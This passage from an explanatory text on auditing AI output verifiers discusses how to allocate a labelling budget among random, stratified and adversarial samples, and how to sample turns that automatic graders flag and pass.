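Moving the first 300 labels to exploit-like outputs is worthwhile because it makes the fault very likely to appear and reduces precision by only about a tenth of a point. Moving another 300 reduces precision by more than three times as much and adds almost nothing to the chance of seeing the fault. The best split will differ in other audits, but the auditor can make the same calculation with rough guesses from a pilot sample.

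A sensible first step is to work out how precise the overall rate must be for the decision that depends on it. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many random labels, so an unnecessarily strict target can use up the whole budget. The auditor can then set a minimum number of labels for each stratum of interest and use the rest of the budget for hand-picked and adversarial cases.

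That last group may not need many gold labels, since constructed variants need none and a search for false positives needs them only for outputs the verifier accepts. A search mainly requires queries and computation.

OpenAI says that its traditional tests take much more manual work than simulations, which can reuse past conversations and existing automatic graders once the software is in place. Human reviewers could not replace those graders by labelling random conversations, because at a violation rate of 0.056%, a sample of 1,000 turns would contain less than one violation on average. Reviewers could check a random sample of the turns that the graders flag and a larger random sample of the turns they pass.
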